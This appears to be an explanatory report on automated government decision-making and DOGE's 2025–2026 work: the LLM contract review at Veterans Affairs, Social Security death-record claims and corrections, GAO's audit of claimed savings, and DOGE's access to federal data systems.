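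Appeals were the last protection, but few people used them. In Michigan, claimants settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period through appeals. The state later reviewed 62,784 others that nobody had appealed. An agency that judged its software by successful appeals would have missed nearly all the errors.

### Do human caseworkers make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of automation point out that people also make mistakes, and that their biases are harder to measure. The evidence supports both points. Michigan reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings in which an investigator took part. Administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of all cases in the year to September 2016, although people who appeal tend to have better cases and bring new facts. Human investigators carried out some of the worst injustices in the Dutch scandal. The IRS researchers could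 test several selection rules on the same returns, which nobody can do with the private judgment of thousands of employees.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent in Michigan suggests that investigators prevented many errors, but the comparison is rough because the agency did not assign cases at random and investigators may have handled stronger ones. "Human involvement" could also mean very little. An agency witness attributed the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in Lawson's court, to an examiner. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the computer's label appeared beside the key steps, which took place seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Staff who did decide cases applied the same rules about silence and used the same averaged wages as the software.

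Scale also counts against automation. A caseworker who misreads the rules harms the people in one caseload, and a colleague or supervisor may notice, whereas Robodebt repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. But a uniform mistake is easier to undo once someone admits it, and Australia could identify and cancel the debts as a group.

Whether a person or software makes the decision therefore matters less than whether anyone obtains evidence that the software did not have. Michigan's interim review offers limited evidence for this, since staff made 15 percent of the reversals after they reached the claimant and got information that had not been in the file.

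## AI reviews of contracts and benefit rolls, 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants with DOGE's teams within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had some 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day. A software engineer working for DOGE used a language model to review them instead, and reporters later obtained the code. In the same months, DOGE searched the Social Security rolls for dead people and began publishing a tally of the money it said it had saved. Auditors had examined the Social Security records before DOGE existed, and they later examined the tally as well.

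### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had nearly 15 years' experience in software but none in health care or government. He started on March 17, 2025, and finished the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool had flagged, showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and published its findings that June.

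The script ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to judge whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which in these contracts contained little more than summary information. OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that VA was already paying for.

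The model listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it used an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked up an unrelated number from the page. The script didn't need a model to find these values, because the government publishes them on USAspending.gov. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

Mistakes about a contract's purpose are harder to correct from a database. The prompt (the model's written instructions) relied mainly on two tests: whether a contract supported "direct patient care", and whether VA's own staff could do the work. It did not include information on how VA operates or which contracts the law requires. Its opening lines, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, included an instruction to spare information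 technology that directly supported patient care. The model still flagged several contracts for internet service, including one that its output described as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged more than 500 contracts on the ground that VA could easily do the work itself. Lavingia acknowledged that VA could not hire people to do it because of a hiring freeze.

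In one case ProPublica described, the first pass returned "not found" for every field. On the second pass, the model treated the contract as administrative support and labeled it "munchable" because there was no evidence of medical work. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. Michigan's unemployment software had made a similar mistake when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud.

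These examples show how the model went wrong, but not how often. To measure its error rate, VA would have had to test the model on a sample of contracts that knowledgeable staff had already judged.

VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan. Lavingia also said people reviewed every contract before VA ended it. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica.

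The numbers give this defense some support. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, while VA said it had canceled nearly 600, not all of them necessarily flagged by the tool. If the reviewers rejected most of the flags, they prevented many of the tool's mistakes. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the canceled contracts had been flagged, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments and another to analyze blood samples for a research project. The true number may be higher, because VA did not give Congress the details of what it had canceled.

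Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025) reported that VA announced 585 contract terminations in March and attributed them to a "deliberative, multi-level review". In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, senators asked VA's inspector general to examine the cancellations and how AI had influenced them.

### Impossible ages in the Social Security file

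Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE, said that the Social Security database listed 20 million people as alive who were "definitely dead". On March 4, 2025, President Trump told Congress that money was going to millions of such people, a claim that ThinkAdvisor's *Social Security Administration Corrects Missing Centenarian Death Dates* (2025) called false. Musk's number was close to one that auditors had published two years earlier, but the same audit had found that almost none of these people were receiving payments.

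The confusion comes from reading the Social Security Administration's Numident file without its separate records of benefit payments. The Numident has an entry for everyone who has ever had a Social Security number. Software that reads only this file can calculate a person's age from the birth date and today's date, and that age keeps rising until someone enters a date of death.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) gives the example of a man who was born in 1895 and died in 1956. His widow drew survivors benefits until she died in 1973. The agency entered his death in the payment record but not in the Numident. By 2025 he would have appeared in the Numident as about 130 years old, although his widow's benefits had ended more than 50 years earlier.

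The SSA's inspector general first reported the problem in *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), which found about 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no date of death on record. Only 35 people that old were known to be alive worldwide. The 2023 audit covered everyone born in 1920 or earlier and found 18.9 million with no date of death. About 44,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, were receiving Social Security payments. The Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 people aged 100 or older were living in the country, so most of the 44,000 could well have been alive. Of the 18.9 million, 98 percent had no current payments and no reported earnings in the past 50 years. The auditors concluded that most had died decades ago, before states reported deaths electronically.

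Leland Dudek, the agency's acting head, also rejected the claim about payments. 401(k) Specialist's *SSA Pushes Back on Claims of Widespread Death Record Fraud* quoted him as saying that people without a death date were "not necessarily receiving benefits". The agency had refused since 2015 to pay anyone aged 115 or older, according to InvestmentNews' *Social Security Administration sets record straight on dead people getting benefits*. The Social Security Administration (2025) also said it already used Medicare records to find people aged 90 or older who had not used their coverage for at least three years, and checked whether they were still eligible.

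Hager (2025), in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, reported that DOGE's team looked for proof of the fraud Musk and Trump had described, but that agency officials thought the team did not know how to look for it. A search for people born in the 1800s will miss a relative who collects benefits for someone who died last year at 85.

The missing dates did cause problems. From 2016 to 2020, employers and individuals reported about $8.5 billion in earnings under 139,211 numbers that belonged to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 wage reports. The $8.5 billion was reported earnings, not money taken from Social Security, and the agency set it aside mostly because the names and numbers did not match. The reports suggest that many people were working under someone else's number. The 2015 audit began after a man opened bank accounts with several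 numbers, two of which belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893. Banks and Do Not Pay could not catch such cases by checking the agency's death records, because those records left these people out.

In 2023 the inspector general recommended adding the missing deaths. The agency refused, saying the work would do little for its own programs and might lead it to record living people as dead. It had earlier estimated that adding presumed deaths would cost $5.5 million to $9.7 million. The auditors replied that marking people as dead carried little risk if they were born in the 1800s and had not worked or received a payment in more than 50 years.

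### The corrections of 2025 and 2026

The agency changed its position under the new administration. In April 2025 Kornfield, Rein and Natanson (2025) reported in *The Washington Post* that the agency had marked about 7.3 million very old people as dead. All had birth dates after 1871 and before March 1905, no earnings in 45 years and no change of address in 50, and none appeared in a database of benefit recipients. A former senior official objected that the agency was assuming these people were dead without clear evidence. The assumption was safe for nearly all of them, since the youngest would have been 120, but a wrong birth date could still have put a living person on the list.

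In a news release, *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (October 20, 2026), the Social Security Administration said it had now added 17 million dates of death, using its own systems and State Department data. It called this the most comprehensive clean-up in its history. In 2023, the agency had told the auditors that it had added dates to more than 10.7 million records since their first report. The new dates meet much of the inspector general's request and should make the death file more useful to other agencies and to banks. The release gave no figure for payments stopped.

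Advocates for beneficiaries told ThinkAdvisor in 2025 that the work wasted trust fund money, a weak objection if the earlier estimate of less than $10 million was roughly right. The more serious danger is to living people, who can lose a bank account, credit or a job offer if SSA lists them as dead. KFF Health News described such cases after the 2025 changes, though they also happened before. In a 2026 audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that 12,504 of the 5.6 million deaths the agency posted in 2025, or 0.22 percent, were wrong. That total is smaller than the 7.3 million people marked as dead by April 2025, so it seems to leave out at least some of the mass corrections, which may have a different error rate.

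A whistleblower alleged that some false entries were deliberate. According to the Miami Herald, the whistleblower said that the agency had marked more than 6,000 people as dead in April 2025, and that some of them later came to its offices. The whistleblower also described a plan to mark 2.7 million more, which the agency said it never carried out.

The October release also covered citizenship. The agency had used data from SAVE, a Homeland Security service that checks immigration and citizenship status, to fill in missing information on about 25 million records, and it was correcting another 8.5 million. Robles (2026), in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*, reported that at least one group had raised concerns about the work. Before the announcement, the privacy group EPIC had called SAVE "error-ridden", and the Fair Elections Center had warned that Social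 Security's own citizenship data were unreliable. SAVE had also begun to search Social Security records, so the two systems now draw on each other and may agree only because one has copied the other's mistake.

### GAO's audit of the savings tally

DOGE published its claimed savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. The total was $215 billion in July 2026, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). GAO audited the portion from contracts, grants and leases, which made up $110.3 billion.

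It tried to match every listed contract with the federal procurement database and every grant with USAspending.gov, then reproduce DOGE's arithmetic. It also checked all 264 leases against the records of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. It randomly selected 31 contracts and 12 grants, within groups, for closer review from the agencies with the largest claimed savings.

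USAID never answered GAO's requests, and a technical fault kept the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) grant files from arriving in time. As a result, GAO could closely examine only 21 contracts with the agencies' help, all at HHS and the Defense Department. This sample is too small and too selective to represent the whole list.

| Type | Entries | Savings DOGE claimed | What GAO could establish |
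|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13,440 | $61.0 billion | $77.8 million released on the 21 contracts it examined |
| Grants | 15,887 | $49.2 billion | Could reproduce the arithmetic for only $1.9 billion |
| Leases | 264 | $113 million | $31.8 million, before moving costs and penalties |

More than a quarter of the contracts had no identifying number on the page. GAO could trace 1,864 of USAID's contracts only because it had downloaded their details before they disappeared from the site in March 2025.

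DOGE said it calculated savings by taking a contract's total potential value, including optional extensions, and subtracting the amount the agency had already committed. Under this formula, if a contract allows spending of up to $100 million and the agency has committed $30 million, canceling it counts as saving $70 million, even if the agency had expected to spend only another $10 million. The formula also omits the cost of settling with the contractor. GAO found that DOGE had followed the formula for only $16.8 billion of the $61.0 billion. Another $12.7 billion matched some other cut to the contract. GAO could not determine how DOGE calculated the remaining $31.5 billion.

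The procurement database showed no termination for contracts that accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. Staff cuts at USAID had left some terminations unrecorded, but GAO thought this made only a marginal difference. Agencies had reduced some of these contracts in other ways. The Air Force, for example, lowered the ceiling on a $12.5 billion technology contract by $3.75 billion, and DOGE claimed $4 billion in savings. The Air Force can raise the ceiling again if it needs to, and an official involved in the contract thought it probably would.

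DOGE had agreed not to cancel the $1.7 billion military health contract after defense officials explained the work. Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion* (2026) reported that the savings claim was never corrected. DOGE claimed $5.7 billion in savings on these two contracts alone, while the agencies had released $77.8 million on all 21 in the sample. Lower ceilings may still prevent some future spending, but the amount is not yet known.

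About $50 million of the $77.8 million apparently came from an HHS contract for medical support related to COVID-19 testing. DOGE had claimed no savings for that contract, and HHS had put no new money into it since 2022.

Some agencies canceled work and then bought it again. DOGE claimed more than $28 million from cuts to a financial management contract that the Air Force ran for a defense security agency. The Air Force extended the contract for six months, then gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract for the same work without competition. GAO found a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security in September 2026. The department had committed nearly $167 million to one contract, ended part of it, and then spent more than $48 million on continuing work (FedScoop, 2026). GAO warned that the department's savings would shrink further if it paid for the same or replacement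 work. Two Democratic representatives, Bennie Thompson and James Walkinshaw, called the findings evidence that DOGE had overstated its savings, Columbia Gorge News reported.

The page gave total lease savings of $113 million, but its entries added up to $53.5 million. GAO then excluded savings attributed to leases that the government was already ending before DOGE existed and to leases that were still active. At least one cancellation cost the government money. The agency changed its mind, but the building's owner refused to withdraw the termination, so the government had to sign a new lease at more than $1.5 million a year above the old rent.

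GAO said the available data could not show whether the claimed savings from contracts and grants were too high or too low. Its only recommendation was that DOGE disclose the known problems with its data on the page. DOGE answered none of GAO's questions and did not comment on the draft.

### How the reviews compare with auditing standards

GAO's Yellow Book requires auditors to have sufficient, appropriate evidence for their findings. The inspector general's 2023 audit and Musk's claim both started from records with a birth date but no death date. The auditors checked those records against payment records, earnings, and death data from Medicare and several states before drawing conclusions. At VA, the model received only the opening pages of a contract and no evidence of how hospitals used the service.

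None of DOGE's work was independent in the Yellow Book's sense. Its teams served an administration that wanted cuts, and DOGE published the results itself. That is normal for a management review, but it can affect which mistakes people look for. ProPublica found that when the prompt's writers clarified it in response to past errors, they were always correcting for too few flagged contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. An independent auditor would also have wanted to know how many useful contracts the model flagged.

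The VA tool was better documented than many government systems in one respect, because Lavingia published a version of the code in late March 2025, with Musk's permission, so outsiders could study the instructions. The Dutch government had refused to disclose the model behind SyRI. But VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract, and DOGE explained little on its Wall of Receipts about how it had calculated its figures.

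The people under review also had less chance to respond than they would in an audit. In its audit, the inspector general printed Social Security's objections in full and answered them. At VA, before Lavingia's tool, staff received an email asking them to defend a contract in one sentence of at most 255 characters. One employee recalled having only a few hours to do it.

The administration's best argument is that audits are slow and agencies can ignore them. GAO's audit of the tally took 14 months, and DOGE's temporary organization had ended by the time the audit appeared. Inspectors general reported the missing death dates in 2015 and 2023, and Social Security still refused to add most of them. The new administration had the agency add 17 million in less than two years. Lavingia said that nobody could have read all of VA's contracts by hand in 30 days, and that even with code it was not really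 possible.

Acting quickly makes the most sense when a mistake is unlikely and easy to reverse. Marking someone born in 1880 as dead fits that description better than canceling a lease or a contract to maintain hospital equipment. The administration chose the 30-day limit itself, and the limit does not explain all of the tool's mistakes. When the model returned "not found" for every field, a few more lines of code could have sent the contract to a person for review.

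## Who had access to federal systems in 2025, and what auditors could establish

DOGE's reviews depended on access to agencies' records. Executive Order 14158, which created DOGE on January 20, 2025, required agency heads to take all necessary steps to give the U.S. DOGE Service "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records, software and IT systems. Access had to be consistent with law, and the service had to follow "rigorous data protection standards". The order included no procedure for cases where an agency's security rules would delay access. In March 2025, GAO began trying to find out who had received access, what they could do with it and whether they had followed the rules.

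The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal technology and help agencies' systems work together. Three more orders in February 2025 assigned the agency teams to work on staff cuts, deregulation, and contracts and grants. In August 2026 GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel in the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that includes the White House. Twenty-seven were special government employees, temporary outside experts who are exempt from some federal ethics rules. At least 128 of the 206 had left those jobs by the end of January 2026.

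Personnel records were also incomplete. Defense One (2026) reported that GAO could not determine the type of appointment for more than 150 people. Ten agencies and the Executive Office did not respond to GAO's requests for records of ethics training and financial disclosures. These gaps matter for data access because an employee's appointment and employer help determine which vetting and training rules apply.

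### How access is meant to work

The standard controls begin before a new user logs in. The agency rates the position by how much damage its holder could do, then investigates the person accordingly. The user takes security training and signs the agency's rules of behavior, which makes it harder to claim later not to have known them. Someone then submits a request that names each system and the rights the user needs on it. Managers and security officers approve the request, and an administrator sets up the account. Someone should then check that the account matches the approval, because an administrator who misreads the form can grant far more access than intended.

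Under the rule of least privilege, the request should cover no more access than the task requires. The main choice is between read access, which lets a user view data and often copy it, and write access, which also lets the user add, change or delete data. Read access to a payment system endangers privacy, and write access also endangers the payments. A reviewer looking for fraud normally needs only read access and has good reason to refuse anything more, since others may doubt evidence that the reviewer could have edited. A user may also get access to a system's source code, which need not expose anyone's records but can reveal weaknesses that an intruder could exploit.

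Other controls protect data once the user has it. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects files on a lost laptop or in an intercepted email unless the key is with them. Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing messages and blocks or reports any that seem to contain sensitive material. It often looks for patterns, such as nine digits arranged like a Social Security number, so it can miss a plain list of names.

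Logs record which account did what, and when. They are good evidence only if the users they track cannot alter them, so an agency should send log entries to a separate server where those users have no write access. If a user can delete entries, an empty log does not prove that nothing happened. Logs also identify accounts rather than people, so if a visitor watches an employee open a record, the log shows only the employee's account.

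None of these controls determines whether the user should have the data at all. Judges examined that question under the Privacy Act in the lawsuits over DOGE's access.

### Treasury's payment systems

GAO got its most detailed evidence from the Bureau of the Fiscal Service. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (April 2026) covers January 20 to April 11, 2025. Most agencies certify their payments through the bureau's Secure Payment System. A second system, the Payment Automation Manager, validates the payment files, screens them for some kinds of improper payment and groups them. The bureau then sends them to the Federal Reserve, which makes the payments. A third system, the Central Accounting Reporting System, collects the payment information for the government's accounts.

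Treasury had approved two kinds of DOGE project at the bureau. One would study how the bureau's payments worked and suggest improvements, and the other would flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. Two DOGE employees, whom GAO calls employee A and employee B, received access for this work.

Employee A had no account on the payment systems. Bureau staff opened the systems and showed A the data A asked for, an arrangement known as "over the shoulder" access. A could ask to see any payment system, and the bureau cannot provide a full list of the ones A saw because the logs do not link those sessions to A. GAO therefore describes its findings on access as preliminary and is still examining Employee A's access.

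Employee B joined Treasury on January 21, 2025, and resigned on February 6. In those 16 days, B received read access to data in all three systems, including personal information in two of them. B could also read copies of the source code for three systems, one of which lets grant recipients withdraw their money.

On January 31 an administrator mistakenly gave B write access to the Secure Payment System. The access request had switched between read-only and read/write several times, and the last entry before approval was for read/write. The bureau corrected the error the next day. GAO checked the account's logs and found no evidence that B had changed any data. Officials said B could not have changed any because B did not receive login details until February 5, when bureau staff gave B a guided tour of the system. They also doubted that B ever knew about the write access.

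GAO tested 14 security controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented five:

| Control area | Fully implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting and ending access | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| System integrity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The control on system changes did not apply because the DOGE team made none, so five out of 13 is a fairer score. GAO still rated the bureau's confidentiality and monitoring controls "substantially implemented", apparently giving some credit for those only partly in place.

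The bureau's technical controls worked better than its procedures. Its laptops had encrypted drives and blocked unauthorized software. When B plugged in a USB device, the laptop prevented B from using it. Plugging it in did not break the bureau's rules, and GAO could not find out what the device was for. Staff also collected and regularly reviewed logs.

But the bureau had not fully implemented any of the five controls on granting and ending access. Treasury had classed B's position as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. It checked B's fingerprints and a questionnaire, then granted an interim secret clearance before the full background investigation. The bureau's policy did not specify how much of an investigation had to be complete before someone could see all the payment data.

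B never signed the rules of behavior. Security officials had assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed, and by the time they asked B, B was resigning. Officials said they had briefed B on protecting the data, but they had no record of what they covered. B did not complete the required training either. The bureau argued that new users had 60 days to finish it and that B had left before then, but B still had access to sensitive systems without the training. When B resigned, the bureau removed B's access on time, but neither the bureau nor Treasury held an exit interview or had B acknowledge a continuing duty to protect the data.

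GAO found one improper disclosure. Employee A asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments that USAID had made between January 22 and 24. It contained the names of more than 350 people, including USAID staff and private individuals, and the amounts paid to them. A emailed it to B, and on January 30 B sent it without approval to two DOGE team members at the General Services Administration. The file had a password, but B included the password in the same email. Because B got the file from A, the disclosure did not depend on B's own access to the payment systems.

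The bureau's data-loss software did not block the email because the bureau had set it up mainly to catch personal data going outside the federal government. Staff found the email only when they examined B's laptop after the resignation, and Treasury disclosed it in court in March 2025. Stricter permissions on B's accounts would not have prevented the transfer, since B had received the file from a colleague and did not get access to payment data until the next day. Software that checked emails to other agencies could have stopped it.

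Bureau officials considered the disclosure "low risk" because the file had no Social Security numbers, addresses or birth dates. That assessment is reasonable for the risk of identity theft, but the file did reveal how much the government had paid named people. Officials said they had discussed the matter with the privacy office, but they could not document whether the privacy officer agreed, because the conversation took place by phone and the office's director had since retired.

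The bureau agreed with three of GAO's six recommendations. It promised to require training before giving anyone access, to check that the access granted matched the approval, and to add controls on sensitive data in emails sent outside the bureau. Treasury's lawyers had told GAO that reviewing every unencrypted email containing payment data sent to other agencies would be infeasible, but GAO had also offered automatic blocking as an option.

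The bureau neither accepted nor rejected the other three recommendations. It said Treasury's security manual already set minimum screening requirements. GAO replied that the manual set them for jobs but not for access to all the payment data. On the unsigned rules, the bureau pointed out that B worked for Treasury, not the bureau, and said Treasury had since introduced a check. GAO had seen no documents showing the check existed. The bureau also said its exit procedures did not apply to Treasury employees, although GAO found no such exception in them.

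According to GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026), the bureau had not implemented the recommendations as of September 2026. GAO plans a second report on DOGE's access at Treasury, which will cover the bureau's systems from April 11, 2025, onward and the rest of the department from January 20. Neither A nor B had responded to GAO's attempts to contact them.

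### Social Security's correction to the court

Much of what is known about DOGE's access at the Social Security Administration comes from a correction that government lawyers filed on January 16, 2026, in a lawsuit by the public employees' union AFSCME and other plaintiffs. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent it to the appeals court five days later. In March 2025, agency officials had made sworn statements about what the DOGE team could see and do. After reviewing records it obtained in or after October 2025, the agency concluded that some of the team's actions were "potentially" outside agency policies or contrary to a court order.

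That order, dated March 20, 2025, temporarily restricted the team's access to personal data. On March 24, Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner, declared that the agency had revoked the access as of that day. According to the correction, one team member had searched personal information that morning in a copy of the Numident, the agency's file of number holders, with the last search at about 9:30. The agency cut off access at about noon, before the lawyers filed Dudek's declaration, so the declaration may have been literally true when the court received it. But the searches took place four days after the order, and the correction does not explain why.

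The agency also granted some new access after the order. On March 26, one member received access to ten groups of data tables that contained personal information. The agency withdrew this access a week later and said the member had never used it to look at personal information. From April 9 to June 11, a member had a call-center profile that gave access to personal data. The agency did not know whether the member had looked at any, because the profile is also used for ordinary call statistics.

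The court had also received an incomplete list of the team's earlier access. A March 12 declaration had left out an employee records system open to three members, a workspace where six members could share data with each other, and a data visualization tool that could connect to other sources of personal information. All of this access ended by noon on March 24.

Between March 7 and March 17, team members used links to share data through a server run by Cloudflare, an outside internet company. The agency had not approved Cloudflare for storing its data and learned about the links only during its later review. It has not been able to determine exactly what the team shared or whether the data are still on the server.

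The March 12 declaration had described continuous network monitoring and safeguards to ensure that "no private or commercial servers" had been integrated with the agency's systems. The agency maintained that this was still accurate, which may be true in a narrow sense, because people can upload a file to an outside server without connecting that server to the agency's network. But the monitoring evidently did not alert the agency to what the team was doing.

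The agency also could not open an encrypted file that one of its employees on the team had emailed to the Department of Homeland Security on March 3, 2025. The team member copied in Steve Davis, then a senior adviser to DOGE's temporary organization, and a DOGE-affiliated employee at the Labor Department. The agency believes the file contained the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, judging from the email and from what it had approved for release to Homeland Security, but it could not check the contents. It does not know whether Davis or the Labor Department employee ever received the password needed to read the file.

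The correction also disclosed a "Voter Data Agreement". In March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two team members to analyze state voter rolls it had acquired. According to the correction, the group wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. One member signed the agreement as a Social Security employee and sent it to the group on March 24, the day the team lost its access. Nobody had reviewed it under the agency's procedures for exchanging data, and the agency learned of it only in November 2025.

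Emails suggested that the group might have wanted the team to match voter rolls against Social Security data. The agency had seen no evidence that anyone gave the group such data, or that employees outside the team knew about the agreement. In late December it referred two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity, to the Office of Special Counsel for investigation.

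The correction is strong evidence for what the government admitted in it, because the government had no interest in making its earlier statements look unreliable. It is weaker evidence that nothing else happened, because the lawyers were passing on what the agency had told them and the agency's review was still under way. Critics sometimes described the correction's contents more firmly than the government had. For example, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, wrote in *Peters Letter to SSA OIG* (2026) that the agency had admitted to actions that were "likely" inconsistent with its policy, but the word used in the correction was "potentially". He was asking the agency's inspector general for a comprehensive investigation.

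The timing also damaged the agency's credibility with Congress. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner in 2025, had promised "a total review" of the agency's databases at his confirmation hearing. In January 2026 the agency assured senators that its systems and data were secure. Days later the government filed its correction (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). In July Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Ron Wyden complained that the agency had still not fully answered their questions.

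### Claims that DOGE copied Social Security files

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, separately alleged that DOGE staff had put a copy of the Numident on a cloud server without following the agency's standard security protocols. His complaint concerned the danger this created rather than a known theft. The agency replied that the data were in a long-standing environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no compromise.

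The January correction does not settle this dispute because it describes data that team members shared through Cloudflare but does not mention Borges's cloud copy. On November 20, 2025, senators asked the inspector general to review his disclosures, and they repeated the request after the correction, according to the *Letter to SSA OIG* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office.

In March 2026 another complaint became public. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused a former DOGE software engineer of taking data with him when he left the government. The engineer had worked at Social Security in 2025 and then joined a government contractor in October. He allegedly told co-workers that he had two restricted databases, the Numident and the Master Death File, which together hold records on more than 500 million people. He also allegedly said that at least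 one was on a thumb drive and that he planned to share data with his new employer.

The Post did not name the engineer or the company because it had not independently confirmed the accusations. The engineer's lawyer denied any wrongdoing. The agency said it had looked into the claims and found no evidence for them, and the company said the same after a two-day internal investigation. In a statement reproduced by Representative Larson's office, the agency said all the named parties had "strongly refuted" the allegations of "a singular anonymous source".

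The inspector general's office told the leaders of four congressional committees that it was starting an investigation into the complaint, according to a document obtained by AP. In a letter to lawmakers dated March 6, the office declined to share more about the complaint because doing so might jeopardize the investigation or discourage other people from coming forward. Its public position was that it does not confirm or deny investigations, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026).

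None of this evidence is strong. The complaint relies on what the engineer supposedly told colleagues, and the denials come from people and organizations with an interest in the outcome. An examination of the engineer's devices and logs of large exports from the agency's database would be better evidence. The inspector general can seek both, but the company could check only its own equipment and staff.

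Both claims remained allegations in November 2026. Bracken (2026) reported in *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* that the nonprofit American Oversight had sued SSA for its emails and texts about DOGE and the databases. According to the lawsuit, SSA had produced no documents in response to the group's requests.

### The labor board

A more serious allegation concerned the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes over unions and unfair labor practices. On April 14, 2025, Daniel Berulis, a member of the board's IT staff, told Congress that DOGE team members had arrived in March and unlawfully accessed its case management systems. He also alleged that they had allowed potential foreign actors to steal data. The board's spokesman, Tim Bearese, denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said the board had investigated Berulis's concerns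 and found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). The board's inspector general then opened an investigation, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025).

GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers a later period, April 16 to July 25, 2025. Board officials told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, the day after Berulis's disclosure. The next day, the board agreed to take two employees from the General Services Administration as its DOGE team. The two employees requested access to seven human resources systems. Board staff created network accounts for both and approved access to two systems. The employees never collected their laptops, so staff did not complete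 the other five requests.

GAO checked the sign-in logs for the two network accounts and found that nobody had used either account. It could not check what rights the board had given the pair on individual systems, because the board had deleted their accounts on those systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them. According to the board, one of the two could have created user accounts and purged documents from the personnel files, while the other could only have viewed, printed and downloaded documents.

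GAO's finding neither confirms nor refutes Berulis's account. He described events in March, and GAO left out everything before April 16 to avoid overlapping with the inspector general's investigation. He also accused DOGE of entering case management systems, while the later requests concerned personnel systems. The sign-in logs are good evidence that the two employees did not use their accounts between April and July. The main allegation still depends on the inspector general's investigation, and its results were unpublished when GAO reported.

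### Six agencies and their missing records

In September 2026 GAO published the results of an 18-month review of DOGE's access at six more agencies. Four of them reported that their DOGE teams had access to a total of more than 23 systems for managing contracts, grants, personnel and finances. The systems contained personal information, but GAO could not determine how much of it the team members could see or whether they could change anything. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did not respond to GAO's requests about access.

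| Agency | Access | Evidence of security controls |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Confirmed varying levels of access to eight systems | Six members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training |
| Department of Education | Confirmed that two of six team members had access, but not how much | Five of six members signed the rules of behavior |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Gave partial information | Two members took basic security training; one had a background check under way and another had one from 2017 |
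| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Gave partial information | No response |
| Small Business Administration | No response | No response |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | No response | No response |

The documents that agencies provided left important gaps. The consumer bureau did not show that its other team members had completed their training, and Education did not produce the sixth member's signed rules despite repeated requests. GAO also asked the securities commission to confirm that the 2017 background check had ended favorably, but got no answer.

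In February 2025, VA's secretary said publicly that DOGE representatives were reviewing the department's contracts. A DOGE engineer built the AI review tool at VA the next month. Without VA's records, GAO could not establish which systems those representatives had used or whether anyone had trained them to protect the data.

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, reported that the consumer bureau, Education and the securities commission cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records. The consumer bureau also called GAO's requests an undue burden and said they showed "a fundamental lack of understanding of federal executive personnel management". The oceanic agency's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior minority-party member.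 DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported that two of the six agencies had challenged GAO's authority.

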